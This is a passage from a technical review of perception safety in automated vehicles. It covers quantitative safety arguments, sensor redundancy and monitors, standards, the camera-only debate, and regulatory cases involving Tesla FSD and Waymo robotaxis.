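For each hazard i, eᵢ is how often the dangerous situation arises, mᵢ is the probability that a hazardous misperception pattern occurs in it, and cᵢ is the probability that this pattern leads to a crash. The residual r covers hazards that nobody has listed. For the pedestrian at dusk, e would be how often the car approaches someone in its lane, and m would be the probability that the detector misses such a person for too long.

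Analysts then split m by conditions that affect only perception, such as dusk and daylight, and weight each part by how common the condition is. Finally, they convert the limit on a pattern of misses into a limit on misses in single images, which engineers can test. This gives a separate requirement for each hazard and condition instead of one average score. When developers retrain the detector, they repeat the tests at the bottom of the argument and recalculate the rest automatically.

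In the worked example, a vehicle using the lidar detector PointPillars approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracker can follow a car through short gaps in detection, so a crash requires at least 14 missed detections during one approach, which lasts at most 55 scans. Salay and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from Karlsruhe and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for each miss rate.

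| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on the probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The probability of a hazardous pattern, weighted by these shares, is at most 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed one approach every 500 m and a crash after every hazardous pattern, which gives a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan. At ten scans a second, this is at most one crash in about 126 hours, far short of the target of 10⁶ hours in the motorway example.

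Almost nine-tenths of this bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because the researchers tested only 67 crowded scans. With 1,479 crowded scans and the same miss rate, the bound for crowded scenes would have fallen from 2 × 10⁻³ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Developers can therefore use the breakdown to see where more test data would help most.

Several steps rest on judgement. The calculation treats misses in successive scans as independent, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual vehicles, which a detector may miss every time. If one stopped car in 10,000 were of such a type, it would add 10⁻⁴ to the bound, doubling it. Analysts must also choose which conditions to separate. The example treats only crowded scenes separately, and all its recordings come from clear summer days, so it contains no evidence about dusk.

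The residual r is equally uncertain. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US list of situations that precede crashes. The list covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the remaining 0.6% could be a starting point for r. The formula makes such assumptions explicit but does not validate them. The listed crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily.

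### Accidents and attacks

An attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness that causes accidental misses. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore combined the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. They applied both to camera perception in Level 3 and 4 cars and examined five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation to new scenes, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness to small changes in the input.

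Poor generalisation and lack of robustness were serious in both analyses. The detector might miss the pedestrian at dusk because its training data included few people in dim light, and an attacker could deliberately show it something absent from that data. In one threat that Pavlitska and colleagues rate as high risk, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, mattered less for safety than for security. Slow processing is dangerous if a brake command comes too late, but Pavlitska and colleagues consider it harder for an attacker to exploit.

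The researchers note that their ratings reflect judgement, not incident data. The comparison is still useful because the two kinds of risk call for different evidence. Engineers can estimate how often a dark coat and dusk coincide, but an attacker can make a rare combination appear whenever a car drives past.

### The evidence behind the methods

Patel and colleagues reviewed SOTIF research from 2018 to 2023. They removed duplicates and off-topic papers from 1,014 search results and kept the 51 peer-reviewed papers that dealt with SOTIF in enough detail. Many of these proposed ways to identify hazards, including STPA and Bayesian networks. Others covered uncertainty, requirements for learned perception or the choice of test scenes.

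The recurring weakness was validation. Researchers had often demonstrated a method on a single function, a simplified model or a simulation, and acknowledged that it still needed testing on real roads. One study of fog covered no other weather, and several papers relied on German accident data that may not apply elsewhere. Many methods also depended on the knowledge of the experts who used them. The review shows that analysts have many methods to choose from, but offers little evidence on which finds the most dangerous scenes. Testing this would require having different teams analyse the same car with different methods, then comparing the scenes they listed with what went wrong on the road.

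### Standards for AI and for cars without a driver

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither ISO 26262 nor the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 (which ISO has listed for revision) explicitly mentions deep neural networks. Three other documents partly fill this gap.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends safety work to data collection, model training and monitoring after release. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars, and mention redundancy, robustness tests and additional training data among its recommended measures. In the dusk example, developers would also have to analyse the training set, specifying how many people in dark clothes and dim light it should contain and justifying the number.

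ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the whole automated vehicle at Levels 3 and 4. It gives guidance on design, verification and validation, so it connects the detector's performance with the rest of the system, including what the car does when it can no longer drive safely. To handle the pedestrian at dusk, developers could improve the detector, but they could also have the car slow down as the light fades or end the trip before dark.

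UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a particular design or a test that the car must pass. Developers have to address a long list of topics, including difficulties specific to neural networks, and justify their claims. Because nobody supervises the vehicle, they cannot assume in the safety case that a driver will brake for a pedestrian the system misses. They also have to define measurements for detecting wrong assumptions in the safety case after release.

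The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) calls ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for AI that learns from data, because it is difficult to specify correct behaviour for every situation and to quantify risk from a finite number of tests. It proposes a probabilistic model of the operational design domain, built from scenarios. This model would give developers a basis for weighting their tests, but it can only contain situations that someone has recorded or imagined.

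### Scenes that nobody has listed

Guidewords, control diagrams and sensor physics help analysts imagine more scenes, but a car on public roads will sooner or later meet one that no list contains. Every method that works from a list has this limit. Test driving alone does not solve the problem. JAMA cites an estimate that demonstrating safety with 95% confidence would take about 11 billion miles.

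One approach is to keep searching for perception failures after release. ISO 21448 includes monitoring during operation, and JAMA wants developers to collect unforeseeable but preventable events and use them to improve later systems. These improvements come too late for the first pedestrian affected. Monitoring is also harder without a driver. In a supervised car, a sudden takeover marks a moment worth studying, even if the system detected no problem. When an unsupervised car fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back in time, there may be no collision, hard braking or log entry. Engineers can find such events only by comparing the car's object list with better information, such as later images or data from other sensors.

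Developers can also restrict the ODD. A car that drives only by day will not meet the pedestrian at dusk, provided that it recognises fading light and stops in time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* argues that, with repeated searches and over ten years of road testing, Waymo's collection of scenarios converges on a representative set for a given ODD. The claim concerns situations where the Waymo car has to respond to someone else's behaviour. It is plausible for one city and its usual traffic, but a representative set can still lack rare scenes, and Waymo has to repeat part of the process when it adds a city with snow.

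A third method, Good-Turing estimation, estimates the probability that the next miss will have a new triggering condition. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of misses. If engineers sort a fleet's 5,000 recorded misses by triggering condition and 50 conditions appear only once, the probability is about 50/5,000, or 1%. If further driving doesn't lower this probability, the search for triggering conditions is far from complete.

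The estimate holds only for the conditions in which the fleet drove, and it depends on how finely engineers sort the misses, since "dark coat at dusk" may be one category or ten. It measures how common unseen causes are, not how dangerous they are. Most importantly, it counts only the misses that someone noticed, so a type of pedestrian that the sensors never register would not appear among the 5,000.

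## Sensor redundancy and detecting loss of sight

An unsupervised car needs something to replace the driver's separate view of the road. It has to detect when its sensors can no longer see well enough, and then slow down or stop before it reaches an object it has missed.

### Two channels and the misses they share

The usual replacement for a supervising driver is redundancy, meaning a second channel that still works when the first one fails. A channel is a sensor together with the software that turns its data into a list of objects. Suppose a car has a camera channel and a lidar channel that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and it brakes if either reports one. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same obstacle is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

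If the lidar also misses 5% of the obstacles that the camera misses, the joint rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. That is 50 times the rate for independent channels. Improving each channel also helps less than it would if the channels were independent. If engineers make each channel ten times better but the lidar still misses 5% of what the camera misses, the joint rate falls to one in 200,000, whereas independent channels would reach one in 100 million.

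Engineers can measure what fraction of the camera's misses the lidar shares with much less driving than they need to measure the joint miss rate. They collect obstacles that the camera missed and count how many the lidar missed too. If the lidar detected all of 59 such obstacles, they can be 95% confident that it shares fewer than 5% of the camera's misses. Collecting 59 misses takes about 59,000 encounters if the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000. To show that the lidar shares no more than 0.1%, as independence would require, they need about 3,000 camera misses and 3 million encounters. They also need a third source, such as people who label the recordings, to find obstacles that both the camera and the lidar missed.

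The rule for combining the channels also matters. A car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle gets the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms become rare, but it misses about one obstacle in 500. With three channels and a majority vote, the car misses an obstacle only if at least two channels miss it, which happens about three times in a million if they are independent. A false alarm also requires at least two channels to report the same nonexistent obstacle.

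### Why channels fail together

Weather can make two otherwise independent channels fail together. Suppose fog is present in 1% of encounters, and each channel misses one obstacle in 20 in fog and one in 2,000 otherwise. Each then misses about one in 1,000 overall. In fog, both miss the same obstacle in one encounter in 400, so fog alone brings the joint miss rate across all encounters to about one in 40,000. A radar would help because fog has little effect on it.

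Training data can have the same effect. If developers train a camera network and a lidar network on recordings from the same drives, and none of those drives passed an overturned trailer, neither network has learned to recognize one. Shared labels are a less obvious cause. Developers may draw boxes in the lidar's point cloud and project them onto the camera images. An object that returned no laser pulses then has no box in either, so the camera network learns to treat it as background. A test with the same kind of labels would not count it as an error when either channel missed the object.

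Buerkle and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can build channels that are both different enough and equally good, since the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves. Software engineers have tried to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, by Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), notes that US aviation guidance discourages reliance on this method because its benefit is hard to quantify.

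Good data on how often single channels fail are also scarce. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) traced one published failure probability for radar to a 1954 paper, and found that the figures for lidar and cameras were described as arbitrary in their source. Their own estimate for a combined lidar and camera system is 0.11 failures an hour, based on 99.16% accuracy over 8,000 images covering 267 seconds. That calculation treats 99.16% as the probability that the system runs for all 267 seconds without a failure. If it is instead the share of images the system got right, about 67 images were wrong, or roughly 900 an hour.

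### How a car can tell that it is not seeing well

A dead camera is easy to notice because the images stop, but most problems are harder to notice. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of test drives in which faults accounted for 14% of disengagements of automated driving and functional insufficiencies for 69%. When there is a functional insufficiency, every part may still report that it is working.

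Plausibility checks compare the object list with what is physically possible. The check by Buerkle and colleagues predicts each object's next position from its speed and heading, and raises an alarm if the object appears elsewhere or accelerates at more than 7 m/s². It catches a car that seems to jump two metres sideways between images, but misses a lorry that the software never detected, because there is no track to test.

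Detecting a miss requires another source of data. Buerkle and colleagues use lidar, processed as little as possible. They divide the 100 m by 100 m area around the car into small squares, mark those where laser pulses hit something above the road, and compare them with the object list. The monitor reports a miss if a square is very probably occupied and no listed object covers it, and a false alarm if a listed object covers only empty squares.

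Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor mainly in a simulator, by adding errors to a correct object list. With squares 0.5 m wide, it detected over 90% of position errors of 0.7 m or more. Plausibility checks detected intermittent speed errors above 2 m/s, but lasting ones only above 6 m/s. They regard an error of about 3 m/s as critical, so the monitor can miss a critical error if the software constantly overestimates a vehicle's speed by 15 km/h (about 4 m/s). It is also poor at detecting when the software places objects too near, though such errors make the car more cautious. On recordings from a real lidar, detection levelled off at about 90%, since the lidar cannot detect objects hidden behind others.

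Confidence estimates are less useful for detecting loss of sight than they sound. A detector assigns confidence only to objects it has found, so a missed lorry gets no score at all, rather than a low one. The car needs an estimate of how far it can currently see. It can get one from things that should be visible, such as lane markings that fade at 40 m when they are normally visible to 100 m. It can also compare sensors. If the radar is tracking five moving vehicles ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the camera is probably blinded.

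Hanselaar and colleagues stress that comparing two different channels can show only that they disagree, not which one is wrong, and both may be wrong. Comparing two identical channels will usually not reveal a functional insufficiency, because both will make the same mistake.

### Monitors and supervisors

Hanselaar and colleagues compare several designs that include these checks. Each design monitors a main system that perceives the road and plans the path.

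| Design | What it can detect | What it cannot detect, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the planned path against the main object list | A path that would hit a listed object | Anything missing from the list |
| Check against a separate, simpler perception system | A path that would hit something the simpler system reports | Objects that both systems miss; the car may brake for the simpler system's phantoms |
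| The same, plus a comparison of the two systems | Disagreements that are not yet dangerous | Shared errors; harmless differences can stop the car |
| Planning only through space that both systems report as free | Objects that the main system alone has missed, with fewer sudden stops for phantoms | Shared errors; the two systems may become more alike as developers work on them together |
| Check against two separate perception systems | Errors that at least one of the two does not share | Errors common to all three; few ways to respond |

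The check in the top row includes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the safe-distance formulas used in the motorway calculation. These formulas keep a car a safe distance behind a lorry only if the lorry is on the car's list of detected objects.

Törngren and colleagues describe a supervisor that can also drive. It has its own sensors and a simpler model of the road, and runs all the time so it is ready to take over. It monitors the main system's error reports, checks whether the car follows its planned path, and estimates the risk of the traffic situation. If the main system has a critical error and does not respond, the supervisor takes control and brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The main system also checks for a regular signal from the supervisor and stops the car safely if that signal ends.

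A supervisory system works best for faults. Törngren and colleagues do not expect it to overcome every limit of the main system's perception, and they leave open how much it could help. It may detect a lorry that the main system has missed, but its simpler, more cautious perception can also react to things that are not there.

Engineers keep a monitor simple so that they can verify it thoroughly and run it on certified hardware, but a simple monitor has less information for ruling out false alarms. A lidar grid registers a cloud of spray or a drifting plastic bag as occupied space, while a trained camera network might recognise it as harmless. Suppose the main system brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours and the monitor once in 1,000. Together they brake needlessly about 11 times in 10,000 hours, and ten of those are due to the monitor. If the main system also has one dangerous miss in that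 time and the monitor catches 95% of such misses, the monitor adds about ten needless brakings for each miss it prevents. That is worthwhile in a car without a driver if an uncorrected miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not in a car with a very reliable driver, who would correct most misses anyway.

Hanselaar and colleagues propose a design in which several complete driving channels check one another, so that the car need not make an emergency stop whenever one of them has a problem. In their simulations, the design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. However, several complete channels cost more than one channel and a simple monitor.

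### Slowing down and stopping

A car that knows how far it can see can choose a speed at which it is able to stop within that distance. With visible distance d, reaction time t and braking a, the speed v must satisfy

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it may drive at up to 114 km/h when it can see 100 m, 78 km/h when it can see 50 m, and 58 km/h when it can see 30 m. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit for 30 m drops to 49 km/h. At these speeds the car can stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, but an oncoming vehicle also covers part of the visible distance.

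The car also has to notice the loss of sight early. If it enters a fog bank at 100 km/h and can suddenly see only 30 m, it covers 127 m while braking gently, at 2 m/s², to 58 km/h. Throughout that time, it is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see. It can brake harder, but then a vehicle behind may run into it.

When slowing down is not enough, the car has to leave its operational design domain in an orderly way and reach a minimal risk condition. Stopping where it is may be the worst choice, and Törngren and colleagues give the fast lane of a motorway and a tunnel as examples. Pulling over is safer but demands more perception, since the car must use its remaining sight to find a gap in the next lane and a free stretch of shoulder.

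A car needs to see even to stop in a straight line. Braking at 3 m/s² from 100 km/h takes just over nine seconds and 129 m. For the first second or two the car can rely on what it saw before the glare or fog, but after that other vehicles may have moved and new obstacles may have come within reach. It can still watch the road ahead if a second kind of sensor works, but it stops blind if all its sensors have failed for the same reason. Which of these happens is the main safety question in the dispute over cameras.

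### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla defends its camera-only design partly by pointing to its results. In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, argued that the company's robotaxis had disproved the experts who insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps, and that Tesla had achieved safe autonomy "with just cameras", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. At the Cybercab launch, Tesla said that the hard part of driving is predicting what will happen next, and that no sensor can do this by itself, according to Notebookcheck's *Cybercab launch signals the end of human drivers*. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras and leave it unclear which sensor the software should rely on.

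Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, considers cameras reasonable for a system that assists a driver or roughly matches human performance. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), he argues that for a driverless car, which should be much safer than people, weak sensing makes safety stop improving too early. He wants lidar and radar alongside the cameras partly because both send out their own signals, so they work in darkness and against a low sun. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has promoted a design in which one channel uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and lidar.

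**Conflicting sensors.** Musk's objection about conflicting sensors describes a real problem. Törngren and colleagues raise the same issue for two channels that disagree, and the designs that compare perception systems do stop for harmless differences. But when the camera is wrong, removing the lidar leaves the error in place and removes the evidence of it. The car also doesn't have to settle every conflict, because it can slow down while it gathers more data. However, in the nuScenes comparison by Kaul and colleagues, adding a camera to lidar was associated with far fewer false alarms for cars but more misses. Adding a sensor therefore does not guarantee fewer misses when the software merges the data before it decides.

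Tesla's customers had driven close to 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by April 2026, and the company uses the data to monitor safety, according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). A fleet of that size will encounter overturned trailers and other rare objects, and retraining can teach the network to recognise them. Retraining helps much less when the image contains no trace of the object. All the cars use cameras, so a situation that blinds one car will tend to blind the others.

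**Photon counting.** Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. This presumably means that the network uses raw brightness values from the image sensor, before they are processed to make a picture look good. Raw values preserve differences in very bright and very dark areas, but they cannot recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum or remove light that a dirty lens has scattered across the image. There is little public evidence. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the US investigation of its visibility warnings, Tesla estimated that an update to the software that detects poor camera sight might have affected three of nine incidents.

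Richter and colleagues repeat the familiar argument that cameras should eventually be enough, since a taxi driver has only two eyes. This makes camera-only driving plausible only up to human performance, and low sun dazzles human drivers. Cost is the stronger argument for Tesla's camera-only approach. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that cameras are cheaper than lidar and that serving the American market would take millions of cars. If a cheaper car really is somewhat safer than human drivers, it could prevent more crashes than a very safe one that few cities get.

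Waymo's crash record supports its design as a whole. Live in the Future, citing the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a 68% lower crash involvement rate over 50 million driverless miles. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in their software, maps and service areas.

### What Tesla changed for the Cybercab

Tesla first sold its camera-only approach in cars with a supervising driver. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By early December the car was also operating in Dallas and was due to begin service in Miami on 10 December, as Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

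The Cybercab has eight exterior cameras and its own branch of the driving software, according to Notebookcheck. It also has washers for its side and rear cameras, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas* (2026), which describes factory footage. Teslarati notes that customers' cars typically lack these washers because an owner can wipe a lens. Passengers cannot switch the Cybercab's climate control off completely because the airflow helps keep the car's view clear, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026).

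Tesla had adapted the Model Y for driverless service earlier in the year. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) describes an extra camera in the front grille and microphones that help detect sirens. The extra camera and the washers deal with blind spots, dirt and a single failed lens. None of these changes gives the car another way to detect a lorry in fog or in front of a low sun.

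The larger change is that the car must respond to a failure by itself. Texas requires operators of driverless services to certify that their vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition without help if the system fails, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). Under Tesla's plan for the Model Y, a car with a hardware or connection problem tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. The cars may drive by day and night in light or moderate rain, fog and snow, but not in floods or heavy rain, or on icy roads. They accept no new rides when Tesla expects extreme weather, and pull over if it arrives unexpectedly.

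A forecast can keep cars away from a storm, but it helps much less with low sun at the end of a particular street or a fog bank in one valley. The car therefore still has to detect those conditions from its own images.

Cybercab passengers can request that the car pull over by using a touchscreen command or an emergency button. Pulling the door lever fully upwards makes the car stop in its lane, although at high speed it may pull over instead. These controls help a passenger who feels ill or sees smoke, but there is no brake pedal to press if the passenger notices a lorry two seconds ahead.

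### The crash record so far

NHTSA's data included eight Cybercab crashes by November. Four happened in the robotaxi service in Austin, all at 5 mph (8 km/h) or less and without injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. In two, another vehicle hit the Cybercab. In the third, a Cybercab with a safety monitor drove into a large pothole full of water. In the fourth, a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge and a pavement and dropped off the kerb.

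The pothole and the concrete edge could both involve perception errors, though the short descriptions don't rule out a planning error in either case. A camera cannot measure how deep a puddle is, and a low edge is hard to see when it is the same colour as the ground. Lidar would probably have measured the edge, but it might not have measured the puddle's depth either, because water reflects much of the light away.

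The other four crashes happened in September, with test drivers supervising Cybercabs that had steering wheels. One happened at 53 mph (85 km/h) on a highway in Philadelphia, and two others caused minor injuries. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* points out that the public cannot tell who was at fault or what the system had detected, because Tesla withheld its descriptions as confidential.

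Figures for the whole robotaxi fleet, which includes the Model Y, are more informative. Tesla counted 3.1 million miles (5 million km) without a safety employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. Tesla reported no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact.

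Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance. At that rate, the chance of having none would be e^(−9.1), or about one in 9,000, so the result is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries, if the estimate applies to the roads they use. Whether it does is uncertain, because the driverless rides mostly avoid highways, and UA.News gives a median speed of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph before the fleet's reported crashes. Service areas in several cities were also limited to quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre, according to a Reuters report cited by Live in the Future.

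The record is much too short to draw conclusions about the conditions that trouble cameras. Tesla's robotaxis drove 113,000 of their 3.1 million miles in rain. At the average human rate, one would expect a third of an injury collision over that distance, with a 72% chance of none. The record is also too short for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have 0.52 of these over all 3.1 million miles, which gives a 59% chance of none. The published figures have no separate category for fog or glare.

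### What remote staff can do

Companies with driverless cars employ people to help the cars remotely. Waymo's staff advise a car when its software can't determine what to do, but the car still drives itself, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Tesla's staff can also drive the car, and two Tesla robotaxis have crashed under remote control. In July 2025, a remote operator took over a stationary car and drove it left, up a kerb and into a metal fence, Samaa TV reports.

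Remote operators cannot be expected to rescue a car from a perception error that leaves two or three seconds to act. Suppose an operator is watching the right car, the video and the brake command together take 0.3 seconds, and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react. At 50 km/h the car travels 25 m before it starts to brake and another 16 m before it stops. Even then, the operator is slower than a driver in the seat, and an operator who looks after several cars will usually be watching another one. In a silent failure, the car doesn't call for help. If the cameras are the problem, the operator sees the same washed-out picture that the software receives.

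Remote help is useful once the car has recognised a problem and slowed down or stopped. A person can judge whether a closed lane is passable, move a car out of a dangerous position or send someone to collect the passengers. When emergency services ask, Tesla can also close the area within 1,000 feet (300 m) of an incident to its robotaxis, normally for about an hour, which protects cars that would have arrived later. All of this needs a working connection, so a car that loses both its sight and its mobile signal in a storm has to stop safely on its own.

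## What regulators treat as a safety defect

American regulators look for different defects in supervised and driverless cars, even when both have failed to recognise what was in front of them. This is because a supervised system that can't see through glare or fog can still warn its driver, while a driverless car has to handle the conditions without one.

Carmakers in the United States certify that their cars meet federal safety standards and do not need government approval before selling them. The regulator, NHTSA, steps in later if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The law covers defects in performance as well as in parts, so a car can be defective even if nothing in it is broken. An investigation usually starts as a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA can upgrade it to an engineering analysis and then press for a recall, though companies often recall their vehicles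 sooner.

The table compares two cases, using NHTSA's opening document on Tesla and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo described its own defect.

| | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD | Waymo's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Investigation EA26002, opened in March 2026 | Recall 26E035, decided in June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,203,754 | 3,871 |
| Defect | The system fails to detect that its sight is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately | The car may drive at speed in a freeway construction zone because it does not recognise the zone or gives priority to avoiding other hazards |
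| Status of the wording | An allegation by NHTSA | A defect that Waymo has acknowledged |

A timely warning to the driver would remove the defect alleged against Tesla, even if the cameras still could not see through the fog. A warning would not remove Waymo's defect, because nobody in the car is responsible for responding to it.

### Tesla's degraded cameras

NHTSA opened its first investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could include failing to slow down. By March 2026 the agency had narrowed the problem to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. At that point it counted nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian.

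NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. An alert that late is almost useless, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in one second, less than half the distance it needs to stop.

Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA reports that in each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These were perception errors, but the alleged defect is FSD's failure to warn the driver. That fits Level 2, where the driver must supervise the system, though in thick fog a warned driver may see no better than the cameras.

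Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers in time. The agency is examining six more incidents and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

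On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, several of them about errors made by the degradation detector itself. The agency asked for counts of the detector's misses and false alarms in two versions of the software, and for the threshold at which each version reacts. It also asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made misses more common. Another request concerned the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024 while removing its chime.

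Tesla had earlier given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only detection, and has asked for the emails, tests and safety assessments behind it. The title suggests that radar helped in some situations, but not how often or in which ones.

Tesla publicly defends the system's abilities and leaves responsibility with the driver. It states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. It has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and chief executive Elon Musk has written that it "can operate in all conditions". When Tesla dropped radar, Musk said its cameras had become so good that radar only added noise, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and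 Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. This matters for safety because the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiments all reported high trust in the car.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation was still under way in October and had not led to a recall, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

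NHTSA treated false alarms more leniently. On the day it sent the letter, it closed a four-year-old investigation of 695,000 Teslas for unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A supervising driver can usually cut such braking short.

NHTSA can investigate how a supervised system drives even though the driver is responsible. In a separate investigation, PE25012, it is examining whether cars with FSD engaged ran red lights and drove against traffic. Both behaviors would fit that description even if the car had warned the driver. The opening document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and 23 injuries.

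### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. According to the recall filing, there were six such events, and the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars get information about closures and respond to them.

A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger on a ride that month described construction signs, lights and distant police, and said the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped its freeway service again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

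The filing leaves two explanations open for the May events. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which can happen even when it detects every cone but doesn't identify that the row closes a lane. Or it may have put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, which would be a planning error. For example, if the software treats fast traffic beside the car as the greater danger, it may steer through a gap between two cones to get away from that traffic.

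Waymo's new software addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down as soon as it detected that it might be in one. A low threshold like this suits a car with no supervising driver. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes, followed by three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one case, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly on the shoulder.

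California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety and noted that fixes made after May had not stopped the incidents. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

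On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. As in the flood recall in spring, Waymo restricted the operational design domain before it had a permanent remedy. It was still working on one at the end of November and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

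Waymo has not published the cause of the autumn incidents. The June software may have been too weak, or the later closures may have differed from those it was designed to handle. Either way, pre-release tests did not predict how the cars would behave in October.

A supervised car may have made a similar mistake on 13 October. Digital Trends reports that a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on. The highway patrol responded that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. Waymo needs a state permit to operate without a driver, and the DMV can restrict that permit. A private owner needs no such permit to use a supervised system, because California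 treats the person at the wheel as the driver.

### Stopped school buses

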